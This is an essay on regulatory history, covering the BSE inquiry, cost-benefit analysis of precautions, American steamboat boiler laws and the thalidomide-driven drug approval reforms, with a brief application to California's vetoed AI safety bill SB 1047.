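In January 1998 the new Labour government set up a three-member public inquiry into BSE under Lord Phillips, a senior judge. The members had to assess the official response up to 20 March 1996 in the light of what people knew at the time, a useful guard against hindsight. They took evidence from more than 600 witnesses and reported in October 2000. The bacteriologist Hugh Pennington wrote in *The BSE Inquiry*, in the London Review of Books, that the report's 16 volumes weighed 25 kilograms and the inquiry cost £27 million.

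### Sensible measures, badly carried out

Phillips and his colleagues concluded that the government had mostly chosen the right measures. They thought it was reasonable to ban the feed, destroy sick cattle and keep offal out of food when so little was certain. But officials took too long over some measures, drafted others poorly and did not make sure firms complied. The inquiry found that most of the people who had to deal with BSE "emerge with credit".

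The inquiry did not extend this verdict to the feed industry. According to Driver's *BSE* (2000), a report in the farming press, it found that feed companies had deliberately flouted the ban on offal in cattle feed, and that thousands more animals caught the disease as a result. Phillips thought the biggest single factor in the spread was that people had failed to realise how little infected material could transmit BSE. That mistake makes the decision to leave the same protein in pig feed a little easier to understand, because traces of pig feed in a cow's ration would have mattered much less if it took a large dose to infect the animal.

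The inquiry's main criticism was of what ministers told the public. It accepted that they had not lied, because they believed the risk to people was remote, and it thought they were preoccupied with preventing an alarmist over-reaction. But it concluded that "this campaign of reassurance was a mistake", as quoted in the press report *Whitehall condemned over BSE*. When the government announced the link with vCJD in 1996, people felt betrayed and stopped trusting official statements about risk. The inquiry was fair to find that ministers believed the risk was remote, but John Gummer had also told Parliament that there was clear scientific evidence of safety, and he could not have got that from his advisers.

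### The lessons on advice, planning and candour

The inquiry's report contains about 160 lessons, many of them about farming. The lessons that apply more widely are mostly about expert committees, planning for bad news, and honesty about uncertainty.

Sir Richard Southwood's 1988 working party left out everyone who had worked on spongiform diseases, to avoid a quarrel among specialists about what the infectious agent was. Phillips thought a committee should include experts in the subject it advises on. The most obvious absentee was Alan Dickinson, who had shown through years of breeding experiments in mice that a single gene controls how long scrapie takes to incubate. Pennington believes that his exclusion "almost certainly" prolonged people's exposure to BSE. That may be too strong. A specialist might have stressed how unpredictable a strain becomes once it has jumped to a new species,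 but the working party also limited its recommendations because it thought the ministry would not accept more, and Dickinson could not have changed that.

The working party's report of 1989 called the risk to people remote but warned that the implications would be "extremely serious" if this was wrong. Until 1996 officials cited the reassurance as though it were settled science. Nick Brown, the agriculture minister in 2001, told MPs that his predecessors had relied on such committees for decisions they should have made themselves (Hansard, 2001). The scientists did not always hear how poorly firms were following the rules, so some of their advice relied on controls that were mainly not carried out in practice. The inquiry wanted scientists to advise on science, and ministers to make the policy and answer for it.

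It also found that nobody had made a contingency plan in case BSE turned out to infect people, although civil servants had raised that possibility with ministers by February 1988. This was a serious omission because a plan would have required few resources, and nobody needed to believe that BSE could infect people in order to make one. Many of those involved just hoped that nobody would find a link to human disease.

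Richard Lacey and Stephen Dealler, microbiologists in Leeds, argued publicly that because BSE had spread to cats, it might also spread to people. A parliamentary committee disparaged Lacey in 1990, and the ministry resented the publicity he attracted. Phillips judged that some of the two men's conclusions were speculative, extreme or wrong, that many had since proved right, and that with hindsight the public concern they caused was beneficial. A minister in 1990 could not have known which of their claims would prove right, but he could have answered their argument about cats, which did not depend on their more extreme claims.

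In April 2001 Phillips summarised his lessons at the Royal Society. The Foundation for Science and Technology's *The BSE Inquiry* (2001) records that he emphasised effective surveillance of animal diseases, strong veterinary epidemiology (the study of how disease spreads through herds) and open communication with the public. These are sound aims, but they concern gathering and sharing information. The inquiry did endorse the principle that uncertainty can justify action, but Van Zwanenberg and Millstone complain that it never explained what precaution would require in practice. A minister who accepted the principle would still not know how much to spend.

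Some people thought the inquiry had been too kind. The parents of one victim asked, through their MP, why nobody was standing trial. Phillips denied that the report was a whitewash. Times Higher Education's *Following that Whitehall herd instinct* reported a widespread view that scientists had got off lightly compared with civil servants. Pennington counted the mistakes that the inquiry attributed to named people, and his figures only partly support that view. Doctors made 18 of them, vets 15, scientists five, other civil servants 17 and ministers four. People with professional or scientific training made nearly two thirds of the mistakes, but most of these were made by doctors and vets working for or advising the government. Van Zwanenberg and Millstone look for fault in how the ministry was set up, which a count of individual mistakes is poorly suited to reveal.

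### Did MAFF's double duty cause the failure?

MAFF had to promote the economic interests of farmers and the food industry while protecting the public from dangerous food. Van Zwanenberg and Millstone argue that these aims contradicted each other and that the ministry failed at both. The inquiry, however, found that ministers had sincerely wanted to protect people's health and that MAFF did not have a policy of favouring producers at the expense of consumers. Van Zwanenberg and Millstone find this hard to reconcile with the evidence the inquiry itself collected.

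The critics have a good case on the early decisions. John MacGregor's reasons for refusing to buy up sick cattle in February 1988 were public spending, exports and the sugar beet growers. Officials left pig and poultry feed out of the feed ban because renderers depended on that market, and they considered each organ's commercial value when drawing up the offal ban. In the inquiry's favour, the ministry introduced a feed ban, a slaughter scheme and an offal ban years before anyone had shown that people could catch BSE. A ministry that served only farmers would probably have done less.

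The disagreement is partly about intention. The inquiry asked whether MAFF had a policy of favouring producers, and it may well not have had one. But a ministry can favour producers without a policy if every proposal goes through officials whose job includes protecting exports, and the minutes show this happening several times.

It is harder to show that a separate regulator would have done better. Van Zwanenberg and Millstone draw on research in 11 European countries, which found that governments were generally less precautionary when one institution both sponsored the industry and protected consumers. Ireland combined the two roles in this way, while Austria split them. The pattern supports their view, but Ireland also had far more beef exports to lose, and a country with a powerful cattle industry may be more likely to give both roles to one ministry. The European Commission's record also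 supports their view. Until 2000 its departments for industry and agriculture handled most BSE policy, and the European Parliament concluded that the Commission had consistently put the internal market before health.

The best evidence that the double duty is not a complete explanation comes from British departments that had no duty to promote farming. Deirdre Hine, the Chief Medical Officer for Wales, and her colleagues objected to categorical statements that beef was safe. A medical officer at the Department of Health replied that he saw no particular Welsh "angle" to BSE and was surprised at the effort they were putting into challenging more senior colleagues. The inquiry also criticised the English and Scottish chief medical officers for joining in the assurances about beef without adding that its safety depended on the controls working.

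The offal ban of November 1989 raised the question of whether schools should stop dissecting cows' eyes, since the eye is an extension of the brain. The Scottish Education Department advised against the practice within about three months. In England, officials worried that it would be inconsistent to stop pupils cutting up something that people could still legally eat. They wrote three drafts, consulted other departments and issued their guidance in December 1992, more than three years after the question first came up. Beef producers had almost nothing at stake in the decision. Phillips again saw the wish to reassure as a cause of the delay, along with an ordinary civil service urge to keep polishing the wording.

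MAFF's double duty to farmers and consumers probably explains why it gave so much weight to exports and costs. The health department was affected indirectly, because MAFF withheld news of BSE from the Chief Medical Officer for well over a year. But the double duty does not explain why officials elsewhere were also slow, secretive and afraid of alarming people. Separating the two responsibilities was a reasonable reform, but it could fix only part of the problem.

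### What governments changed

The Labour government accepted that MAFF's remit contained a contradiction, and the Food Standards Agency opened in April 2000 with consumer protection as its main objective. The agency's board meets in public and publishes its advice to ministers. Brown told MPs that scientific committees now had members representing consumers, and that SEAC, the BSE advisory committee, now had a secretariat drawn from MAFF, the Department of Health and the Food Standards Agency. Under new guidelines, he said, departments were to seek a wide range of scientific opinion where there was uncertainty. The Freedom of Information Act 2000 gave people a legal right, with exceptions, to see information held by public bodies.

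David Heath asked why the government had resisted amendments that would have written into the Act a right to the factual advice ministers receive. Brown answered that scientific advice would be public but that ministers were entitled to consider policy options in private. The distinction is reasonable in principle, but BSE showed that it is hard to apply. Southwood's committee had mixed judgements about what was politically possible into advice that the public took to be purely scientific. Robert Maclennan pointed out that unless Brown's promises of openness became law, they would last only as long as he was in office.

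The separation of duties was also incomplete. The agriculture ministry, and then the department that replaced it in 2001, kept control of animal disease, so officials responsible for farming would still learn of a new cattle disease before a food regulator did. Malcolm Ferguson-Smith, a pathologist and one of the inquiry's three members, was not confident that anyone had absorbed the report. Just Food quotes his fear that it would become a "£26m doorstop" and his view that one or two of its lessons had certainly not been learned.

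The European Commission moved scientific advice on food to its consumer protection department after the 1996 crisis, and in 2000 it moved the power to regulate there too. It also proposed an independent food authority that would supply the science and leave the decisions to the Commission, which the EU created in 2002 as the European Food Safety Authority. Its design follows what van Zwanenberg and Millstone recommended, since the people who estimate a risk do not decide how much of it the public should bear.

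### Ten lessons from two economists

Aldy and Viscusi (2013), in *Risk Regulation Lessons from Mad Cows*, came at the same history from the United States, where BSE never became a major problem. They are economists. They criticise the British government for missing the risk to people and then losing the public's trust, and American agencies for never fully comparing the costs and benefits of their rules on BSE. In brief, their ten lessons are:

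1. Learn from risks that other countries have already faced.
2. Protect public trust, because people ignore warnings from a source they do not believe.
3. Expect alarm when a risk is new or when experts contradict each other.
4. Choose the policy with the largest expected benefit after costs, using average estimates of risk and not the worst case.
5. Put a present value in money on both benefits and costs.
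6. Judge public concern by what people do as well as by what they tell pollsters.
7. Adjust policies as information arrives.
8. Spread spending so that an extra dollar buys the same reduction in risk wherever it goes.
9. Let exporters test their beef for BSE.
10. Work out how buyers would understand a "tested for BSE" label before allowing one at home.

The ninth lesson comes from a lawsuit. In December 2003 American inspectors found the country's first cow with BSE, an animal imported from Canada. Japan and South Korea banned American beef, and total beef exports fell by 75%. Creekstone Farms, which wanted to sell expensive cuts to Japan, estimated that it was losing about $200,000 a day in revenue. It built a laboratory to test its cattle with the same kit the US Department of Agriculture used. The department stopped the manufacturer from selling Creekstone the kits.

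The department argued that the tests were "worthless" on healthy young cattle. Most American cattle go to slaughter before age two, and an infected animal that young would rarely test positive. The department tested about 750,000 cattle over 26 months, concentrating on those at highest risk, and found only two more cases. A district court ruled for Creekstone in 2007, but an appeals court reversed that ruling in 2008.

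Aldy and Viscusi agree that the tests would have done almost nothing for safety. They object to the ban because governments do not normally stop firms from spending their own money on something useless, and because the tests were useful to Creekstone, whose customers' governments wanted them, even if for poor reasons. Aldy and Viscusi are more cautious about labels for American shoppers, since a "tested" label could suggest that untested beef is dangerous. The department's concern about misleading people was therefore real, but it was a much better argument against a domestic label than against a certificate for Japan. Officials in both countries gave up information that would have cost them little, the department when it banned Creekstone's tests and MAFF when it passed up a survey of cattle in abattoirs.

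Some of these lessons are hard to follow early in a crisis. The American feed ban of 1997 came before scientists fully understood the disease, and Aldy and Viscusi note that regulators did not assess the benefits of the first wave of American measures. But they think the most worthwhile measures had probably been taken by the time they wrote. If so, regulators found the best measures without the full analysis recommended in the fifth lesson, largely by following the first lesson and watching Britain.

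The fourth lesson, to use average estimates, is the most contentious. In 1999 John Collinge forecast anywhere from about a hundred further deaths to a million. Aldy and Viscusi say that the worst-case forecasts caused undue alarm and relied on unrealistic assumptions about how long the disease incubates. The outcome supports them. When Brown told MPs in February 2001 that 86 people had died, and declined to predict the total, almost half of the 178 British deaths counted so far had already happened.

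But the worst case can still account for most of an average. Suppose that in 1999 someone had given a 1% chance to a million deaths and a 99% chance to a hundred. The average would have been about 10,100 deaths, nearly all of it from the 1% chance. An official using the average would still have had to decide how much weight to give the extreme forecast, and in 1999 there was little evidence for that decision. All the patients whose genes had been tested by then had the same version of the prion protein gene, which roughly 40% of the population shared, and nobody knew whether the other 60% were safe.

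### A worked example of cheap and costly precaution

A simple calculation shows when such disagreements about probability matter. The basic test, whether the probability *p* of a loss *L* makes a precaution worth its cost *C*, assumes that the precaution prevents the whole loss. Few do. If it prevents only a share *s*, it pays on average when

p × s × L > C, or p > C / (s × L).

The right-hand side of the second form is the break-even probability of harm, above which the measure is worth its cost. For BSE, we can take the loss to be the £4.2 billion of forecast public spending. A later official estimate, cited in *Learning the Lessons of the BSE Crisis*, was £3.7 billion net, which makes little difference. For the worst forecast, we can assume a million deaths valued at £1 million each, or £1,000 billion.

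| Measure | Cost | Loss | Share prevented | Break-even probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove sick cattle | £1.5 million | £4.2 billion | All | 0.04% |
| Remove sick cattle | £1.5 million | £4.2 billion | 1% | 3.6% |
| Slaughter the herd | £12–15 billion | £4.2 billion | All | Never pays |
| Slaughter the herd | £12–15 billion | £1,000 billion | All | 1.2–1.5% |

If removing the sick cattle had prevented the whole loss, it would have been worthwhile even at a risk of about one in 2,800. It could not have prevented the whole loss, because most infected animals looked healthy and people had been eating them for years. Clare Tomkins, who died of vCJD in 1998, had been a vegetarian since 1985, the year before vets identified BSE. If she caught the disease from meat, no measure open to MAFF could have saved her. But even if the scheme had prevented only a hundredth of the loss, it would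 have been worthwhile at a risk of 3.6%. MacGregor could have accepted the scheme without a good estimate of the risk, as long as he thought the risk was not tiny, and his officials had told him that they could not rule it out.

On these figures, slaughtering the national herd would have been a mistake even if a minister had known for certain that the crisis was coming. It would have been justified only if the chance of the worst forecast, a million deaths, was more than about 1%. That chance was much lower than the chance that anyone at all would catch BSE, and no one in 1988 could have said whether it was above or below 1%, so there was no sound basis for the decision. A government in that position would do better to spend money on experiments and surveys that might narrow the range of estimates.

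The same formula can give the maximum value of a measure. The brain and spinal cord hold about 90% of the infectivity in an animal near the end of the incubation period, according to figures that Aldy and Viscusi reproduce from an American risk assessment. If an early, well-enforced ban on those tissues had cut the £4.2 billion loss by the same proportion, which is a large assumption, it would have been worth up to £38 million at a probability of 1%. Such a ban was probably the best option available, since slaughterhouses could remove the tissues fairly easily and earned little from them.

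The calculation counts public spending but not lost trade. Ten years without beef exports worth £700 million a year would add £7 billion, bringing the loss close to the cost of slaughtering the herd. That figure overstates the damage, though, because some of the beef and land found other uses, and killing 12 million cattle would also have stopped exports. The calculation also ignores who pays and who suffers. At £1 million each, the 178 British deaths come to £178 million, about 4% of what the government spent, so the deaths hardly affect the result. Many would regard that as a reason to distrust the method, or at least the assumed value of a life. The calculation also treats each measure as a single decision, when the main advantage of a cheap early step is often that officials can extend or drop it once they know more.

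### The ban on beef on the bone

The new caution was tested in December 1997, when the government banned the sale of beef on the bone, such as ribs and T-bone steaks. SEAC had considered the dorsal root ganglia, clusters of nerve cells beside the spinal cord that stay on the bone when a butcher cuts the joint. It estimated about a 5% chance that they would cause even one extra case of vCJD in the following year. Van Zwanenberg and Millstone praise the committee for setting out the likely consequences of several courses of action and making clear which decisions belonged to ministers.

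Farmers, butchers and opposition politicians called the ban excessive, and the figures support them. If a life is valued at £1 million, preventing a 5% annual chance of one death is worth £50,000 a year. The ban affected every butcher and restaurant in Britain, so it surely cost more than that, and more than the £500,000 a year it would have been worth if a life were valued at ten times as much. In the American figures, the ganglia hold under 4% of a late-stage animal's infectivity and none before 32 months after infection, and cattle over 30 months old were already barred from food.

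Ministers could reply that the estimate might be wrong, as earlier ones had been, and that the beef market could not survive another broken assurance. This argument has some merit, given that March 1996 was less than two years earlier. But they could instead have published the risk and let people decide, which would have suited the new policy of openness. Shoppers could have acted on that information because they can see the bone in a steak, unlike the nervous tissue in a cheap pie. The government lifted the ban in December 1999.

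## Steam boilers and thalidomide: laws written after deaths

Britain's Food Standards Agency opened four years after ministers admitted that BSE had spread to people. Many older safety systems also began after a disaster, and two American ones have been running long enough to judge their results. Congress first required inspections of steamboat boilers in 1838 and strengthened the requirements in 1852. It tightened the rules for approving new medicines in 1962 because of thalidomide.

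### Explosions on the western rivers

The first deadly boiler explosion on an American steamboat happened in 1816, nine years after Robert Fulton launched the first commercially successful steamboat. Over the next three decades, according to Invention & Technology's *The Future Of An Explosion*, 185 steamboats blew up on the Mississippi, the Ohio and other western waters, and 45 in the rest of the country. The historian Louis Hunter put the national death toll between 1816 and 1848 at about 3,270.

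Western boats ran on simple high-pressure engines, and trained engineers were so scarce that some engineers had served apprenticeships of only three months. Most explosions happened at or near a dock. According to *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux* (Langlois, Denault and Kimenyi, 1994), this was because the pump that fed water to the boilers ran off the main drive shaft and stopped when the boat did, while the crew kept the fires going to save time. As the water level fell, the fire heated the exposed metal and weakened it. Crews knew that low water was dangerous but not why. One popular theory was that water in a hot boiler broke down into hydrogen and oxygen, and that the hydrogen exploded.

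In 1830 an explosion on the *Helen McGregor* killed perhaps sixty people at Memphis, and the House of Representatives asked the Treasury secretary, Samuel Ingham, to investigate. Ingham paid an estimated $1,500 for experiments at the Franklin Institute, a Philadelphia society for the practical application of science. The federal government had never before funded private research. A team under the scientist Alexander Dallas Bache built two small boilers, one of glass and one of iron, and burst others in an abandoned quarry. They disproved the theory that exploding hydrogen burst boilers. Many engineers also believed that water pumped into an overheated boiler flashed into steam and burst it, but the team found that adding water lowered the pressure. They also showed that a slow rise in pressure could be as deadly as a sudden one.

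In reports in 1836 and 1837, the institute recommended inspections, minimum standards for equipment and crews, and penalties for breaking them. The Senate passed a bill in January 1838, but the House did not pass it until after the *Moselle* blew up near Cincinnati that April and killed about 150 people.

This warning came with a tested account of the cause, which few early warnings do. Even before the experiments, a panel advising Philadelphia's city council had given a useful warning in 1817 without knowing why boilers exploded. It recommended testing them as gunsmiths tested barrels, and fitting a second safety valve that the crew could not tamper with. The state legislature ignored the advice, and Congress took 35 years to require much the same measures.

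### The Acts of 1838 and 1852

The 1838 Act required federal judges to appoint inspectors, who had to check boilers twice a year, but it set no standard for a safe boiler. The owner paid $5 for each inspection, and this was the inspector's only income, so a strict inspector risked losing money. Langlois and colleagues say that many inspections were perfunctory or fraudulent, and that even a thorough look at a boiler was nearly useless without a pressure test. The Act also treated an explosion as evidence of negligence unless the owner could show otherwise, but few victims sued, partly because many owners could not pay damages. Congress had little excuse for passing such a vague law, since it already had the institute's reports.

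More disasters followed. An encyclopedia entry on the *Steamboat Act of 1852* puts the toll in the eight months before that law at more than 700 deaths in seven boiler explosions. This seems too high. Langlois and colleagues' figures imply 238 explosion deaths on the western rivers in the whole of 1852, so the larger number may include fires and collisions. Congress passed a much more detailed law that August:

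- Inspectors had to test each boiler once a year by filling it with water at one and a half times its working pressure. Water hardly compresses, so a weak boiler would leak or crack under the test without exploding.
- The working pressure could not exceed 110 pounds per square inch.
- Boilermakers had to use iron plate stamped with its quality.
- Each boat needed a safety valve in a locked case, and the penalties for tampering with a valve included 18 months in prison, according to The Waterways Journal's *Subchapter M Is the Latest in a Series of Marine Regulatory Systems* (2018).
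- Engineers and pilots needed a federal licence.

The president appointed nine supervising inspectors to oversee the local ones. The government now paid for inspections, as western boat owners had wanted. Owners also persuaded Congress to drop the rule that treated an explosion as evidence of negligence. Boats that carried no passengers stayed under the old law for many years.

Some of the new equipment caused trouble. The Treasury introduced a device called the Evans safety guard, which engineers disliked so much that Bernhardt (2008), in *The Practical Engineers' Rebellion*, treats it as a failure of scientific technology.

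### What the inspections achieved

The historian John G. Burke wrote the best-known account of these laws, *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power* (1966). He argued that the deaths, and pressure from people who understood the technology, gradually weakened the belief that an entrepreneur's self-interest "sufficed to guarantee public safety". He also argued that the steamboat laws set the precedent for later federal regulation.

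Langlois and colleagues, who are economists, objected that Burke had never checked whether the unregulated system was failing. More people died partly because far more people were travelling. They combined estimates of traffic on the western rivers with a corrected list of explosions, and their yearly figures add up as follows:

| Years | Explosions | Deaths | Deaths per 100 million person-miles |
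|---|---|---|---|
| 1831–38 | 63 | 735 | 24.6 |
| 1839–45 | 61 | 450 | 7.7 |
| 1846–52 | 90 | 1,107 | 10.1 |
| 1853–60 | 47 | 578 | 2.8 |

Deaths per mile fell by 69% after the useless Act of 1838 and by 72% after the useful Act of 1852, so a simple before-and-after comparison makes the two look almost equally effective. The year of the *Moselle* explosion inflates the first fall, and steamboats were also getting safer for other reasons. Boilermakers learned from experience, and in the years just before 1852 many boats acquired a separate "doctor" pump, which kept supplying the boilers with water while the boat was docked.

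Langlois and colleagues found a clear effect for the Act of 1852 and none for the Act of 1838, using a regression that allowed for the long-run trend, the age of the fleet and crowding on board. They also projected the rate of explosions per mile if the earlier pattern had continued. At that rate, the actual traffic would have led to about 131 explosions between 1853 and 1860, but only 47 happened. At about 12 deaths per explosion, a rough estimate is that the 1852 Act may have saved around a thousand lives in those eight years. The projected rate was more than four times the actual rate in 1853 but less than twice the actual rate in 1860, so the Act may partly have brought forward improvements that were coming anyway.

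Langlois and colleagues nevertheless suggest that federal research may have done more for safety than federal rules, though their own evidence gives little support for this. The Franklin Institute's report had a separate printing of only 500 copies, and few people on the rivers knew of it. The Commissioner of Patents issued 10,000 copies of long extracts in 1849, but Langlois and colleagues found no significant break in the trend at 1850. The research probably did more good once the Act required sound iron and enough water in the boiler, because engineers then had to follow its findings whether or not they had read them.

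The Act's effect depended heavily on enforcement. A campaigner for it boasted in Scientific American's *The New Steamboat Law* that no passenger had died on the Mississippi or its tributaries since the Act took effect in January 1853. By 1858, Scientific American's *Mississippi Explosions* was again calling western boats "floating coffins" and suggested that inspectors had grown lax.

Boilers were also only one cause of death on steamboats. Of 474 deaths that *Scientific American* listed for 1860, 308 were in collisions, nearly all in the loss of the *Lady Elgin* on Lake Michigan. This may be why *The Waterways Journal* reports a smaller early improvement: steamboat deaths in the eight years after the Act were 65% of the previous total. By its figures, the death rate fell over thirty years from one in 55,174 people carried to one in 1.7 million.

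### Steamboats, meat and California's SB 1047

*Boiler Wrecks, Tainted Meat, and Other Red Flags*, published in the Washington University Law Review in 2026, applies this history to Senate Bill 1047, a California AI safety bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024. The bill would have covered AI models trained with more than 10²⁶ computer operations at a cost of more than $100 million. Their developers would have had to assess the risk of catastrophic harm and be able to shut a model down completely.

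The article compares the bill with several older laws. The Steamboat Act of 1838 failed because it left inspectors to decide what was safe, and the bill similarly left technical details to a state agency and a new board. The Act of 1852 set proper standards but relied on local officials. In 1865 the *Sultana*, carrying more than 2,400 people and a badly patched boiler, exploded and killed an estimated 1,700. Congress responded in 1871 by creating a central inspection service. The Pure Food and Drug Act of 1906 regulated labels and required officials to prove that a product was harmful. The Meat Inspection Act of the same year suited the big meatpackers, who had won a promise that taxpayers would pay for the inspections. Britain's Locomotive Act of 1865 required a man with a red flag to walk ahead of every self-propelled vehicle, which held back motor cars until Parliament repealed the rule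 in 1896. The article concludes that regulation succeeds "only" when it combines technical expertise, central oversight and the means to adapt.

The steamboat record supports the call for expertise and clear standards, since the detailed Act worked and the vague one did not. It gives less support to central oversight. The clearest fall in explosions came after 1852, nearly two decades before the central service existed. Bad inspection also continued under the service, although the article says that steamboat safety needed no massive reform after 1871. In 1904 the excursion steamer *General Slocum*, which had rotten life preservers, caught fire in New York, and about a thousand people died. According to a letter in the inquiry papers, reproduced by the U.S. Coast Guard, the head of the service could hardly supervise its local divisions and had to rely on "the fidelity and energy of the local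 heads".

The advice to be precise also conflicts with the advice to be adaptable. The red flag law set speed limits of four miles an hour in the country and two in towns, and this precision made it absurd once lighter vehicles appeared. The article criticises SB 1047 for leaving details to an agency, yet it praises the Act of 1871 for giving an agency broad power to make rules. The cases would better fit a narrower principle, that the law should specify what engineers can already measure and let an agency revise the rest. The word "only" is also too strong, because the article mostly examines laws it regards as failures. It would need to examine successful laws too, to see whether they share these features.

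Its best criticism of the bill, which doesn't depend on the steamboat history, is that the bill covered only models that passed both an operations threshold and a $100 million cost threshold, while computing keeps getting cheaper. In one projection, the cost of a 10²⁶-operation model falls from about $155 million in 2024 to $31 million in 2029, so the bill would have stopped covering equally powerful models. The state agency could have changed the operations threshold but could not have lowered the cost threshold.

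### Why Germany and Britain sold thalidomide

Congress moved the burden of proof to drug makers in two steps. In 1937 a company sold an antibacterial drug dissolved in diethylene glycol, which is poisonous, and more than 100 people died. The following year Congress required makers to send evidence of safety to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before selling a new drug. If the agency did not object within 60 days, the maker could sell it.

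West Germany and Britain had no such rule in the 1950s. The German company Chemie Grünenthal began selling thalidomide as a sedative in October 1957, under the name Contergan. The drug met a need, because people often died of overdoses of barbiturates, the usual sleeping pills. Grünenthal advertised it as harmless because laboratory animals had survived enormous doses, and Germans could buy it without a prescription. Distillers, a British drinks company with a pharmaceutical business, sold it as Distaval from April 1958 and told doctors that pregnant women could take it safely, though neither company had evidence for this.

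Thalidomide damages the fetus if the mother takes it between about the 20th and 36th day after conception, when many women do not yet know they are pregnant. Children were born with shortened or missing limbs, and often with damage to the ears, eyes or internal organs. Nerve damage in patients had been an earlier sign of harm. From 1959 German doctors saw numb hands and feet in patients who had taken the drug for a long time, and in December 1960 the British Medical Journal printed a letter from a Scottish doctor, Leslie Florence, who asked whether thalidomide was to blame. The companies regarded the nerve damage as a manageable side effect and kept selling the drug.

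In November 1961 Widukind Lenz, a Hamburg paediatrician, told Grünenthal that he suspected thalidomide was causing the malformations. The company withdrew the drug within two weeks, under pressure from the press, and Distillers followed a few days later. William McBride, an Australian obstetrician, had independently come to suspect the same thing. The link was easier to notice because the limb defects were extremely rare. A drug that modestly increased a common defect could have stayed on sale much longer.

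Nobody knows exactly how many children thalidomide harmed. The usual estimates are about 5,000 in West Germany and 2,000 in Britain, with some 300 recognised survivors in Japan and more than 100 in Canada. The official American count is 17. The world total probably exceeded 10,000, and around 40% of the children died in infancy. These estimates leave out miscarriages.

### Frances Kelsey and the 60-day clock

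The American count is low because of Frances Kelsey, a doctor and pharmacologist who had joined the FDA in August 1960. A month later, Richardson-Merrell applied to sell thalidomide, and the agency gave her the file as an easy first assignment. She found that many of the doctors' reports read like testimonials and that the company could not properly explain how the body absorbed the drug. Each time she declared the application incomplete, Merrell had to resubmit it and the 60-day review period began again.

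Merrell complained to Kelsey's superiors and contacted the agency about 50 times. In February 1961 Kelsey read Florence's letter. She reasoned that a drug that damaged an adult's nerves might also harm a fetus, and asked the company to show that the drug was safe in pregnancy. Merrell could not, and withdrew the application in March 1962.

The United States had more than four times as many births as Britain, so at the British rate about 9,000 American children would have been harmed, though American doctors might not have prescribed thalidomide as freely. But existing law did not require Merrell to tell the FDA when it gave about 2.5 million tablets to more than a thousand doctors for "investigational" use. Several hundred of the patients were pregnant.

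Kelsey held thalidomide back without foreseeing the limb defects. The 1938 law let her do so because the drug's maker had failed to answer a reasonable question. A British official with the same suspicion would have had no such power. Her success was still precarious, since a less stubborn reviewer could have let the 60 days run out.

### What the 1962 amendments required

Senator Estes Kefauver had been investigating drug companies since 1959, mainly over their prices, and by the summer of 1962 other senators had stripped his bill of much of its force. Then the Washington Post told Kelsey's story. Congress passed the Kefauver-Harris Amendments unanimously, and President Kennedy signed them that October. They made several changes:

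- A company had to show by "adequate and well-controlled investigations" that a drug worked, as well as that it was safe.
- Silence from the FDA no longer counted as approval.
- A company had to notify the agency before testing a drug on people, and investigators had to obtain the patients' consent, with some exceptions.
- Companies had to report harmful effects after a drug went on sale.

The requirement to prove effectiveness had little to do with thalidomide, which was an effective sedative. Reformers already wanted the rule, and the disaster gave Congress a reason to pass it. The end of automatic approval and the controls on testing responded much more directly to what had happened in the United States.

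Britain set up a voluntary Committee on Safety of Drugs in 1963 and passed a licensing law in 1968. West Germany did not adopt a full approval law until 1976, almost fifteen years after Grünenthal withdrew thalidomide.

### The cost of slower approval

Economists soon asked how much the delay was harming patients. Sam Peltzman found in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (1973) that companies had introduced about 42 new drugs a year in the United States between 1951 and 1962, but only about 16 a year from 1963 to 1970. He attributed the whole fall to the amendments and estimated that they cost consumers as much as a 5–10% tax on prescription drugs. William Wardell, a pharmacologist, called the problem a "drug lag". He reported in 1973 that new drugs available only in Britain outnumbered those available only in the United States by nearly four to one.

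In *The Safety and Efficacy of New Drug Approval* (1985), Dale Gieringer estimated that the delay caused between 21,000 and 120,000 American deaths a decade, while the FDA's extra strictness prevented about 5,000 casualties, or 10,000 at most. Even his lowest estimate of deaths from delay exceeds his highest estimate of casualties prevented, which favours faster approval.

Such totals depend heavily on which drugs one counts, as the heart drug practolol shows. Wardell estimated that practolol, which the FDA never approved, could save 10,000 American lives a year. By the mid-1970s, British doctors who prescribed it had found that it scarred some patients' eyes and abdominal linings, and its maker withdrew it from general use. But Wardell was right about the broader class of drugs. Other beta blockers do prevent deaths after a heart attack, and the FDA approved none for that purpose until 1981.

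Peltzman's comparison has a similar weakness, since new drugs became scarcer elsewhere too. Henry Grabowski, John Vernon and Lacy Glenn Thomas (1978) found that the number of new drugs companies discovered per dollar of research fell about sixfold in the United States during the 1960s and about threefold in Britain, where the rules were looser. On that comparison, the amendments explain part of the American decline, but the easiest discoveries may also have been running out. When the FDA reviewed drugs sold before 1962, it found about 1,050 of some 3,400 ineffective, although Peltzman thought that few useless drugs had been on sale then.

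Later evidence suggests that an approval system can be made faster without being abandoned. From 1992, drug companies paid fees that let the FDA hire more reviewers, and in return the FDA agreed to deadlines for its decisions. Tomas Philipson and colleagues (2008) estimated that the quicker decisions saved between 140,000 and 310,000 years of life, and that drugs later withdrawn for safety reasons led to the loss of at most 56,000. But Daniel Carpenter and colleagues (2008) found that drugs approved just before a deadline were more likely to have serious safety problems afterwards. So some of the delay in the 1970s and 1980s probably came from a shortage of staff and didn't benefit patients, though reviewers did need part of the extra time.

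A regulator can err by approving a harmful drug or by delaying a useful one, and the victims of the first error are more visible. A child with missing limbs can be identified and can testify, while a patient who dies before a useful drug arrives seldom knows that it existed. An official who fears a scandal therefore has a reason to delay approval too long.

### What made inspection and approval possible

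Boilers burst when the pressure exceeded what the metal could bear, so an inspector could test one in a day by applying extra pressure with a hand pump. Medicine has no test as good. Rats can tolerate thalidomide doses that would severely harm a human fetus, so even a careful company that tested the drug on pregnant rats in 1956 might have found nothing. Researchers produced the limb defects in rabbits only in 1962, when they knew what to look for. Drug regulators make up for weak tests by using several in sequence, from animals to a few volunteers to large trials, and then collecting reports from doctors. This takes years and causes much of the drug lag.

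Both systems also regulated products that stayed the same after testing. By about 1840, western steamboat engines had a standard design, with cylindrical boilers of quarter-inch wrought iron, so a rule about iron plate remained useful for decades. A drug is a particular molecule at a stated dose, and the tablet sold in the pharmacy matches the one tested in the trial. A similar approval system for AI models would have to define the fixed product being approved.

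A test and a fixed product were not enough without people who could use them. Steamboat owners paid the inspectors of 1838, who had no standard to enforce. Later inspectors had a public salary, a pressure gauge and the power to order changes, though these did not prevent the boiler explosion on the *Sultana*. Kelsey had the training to see that the evidence for thalidomide was poor and the legal right to reject it.

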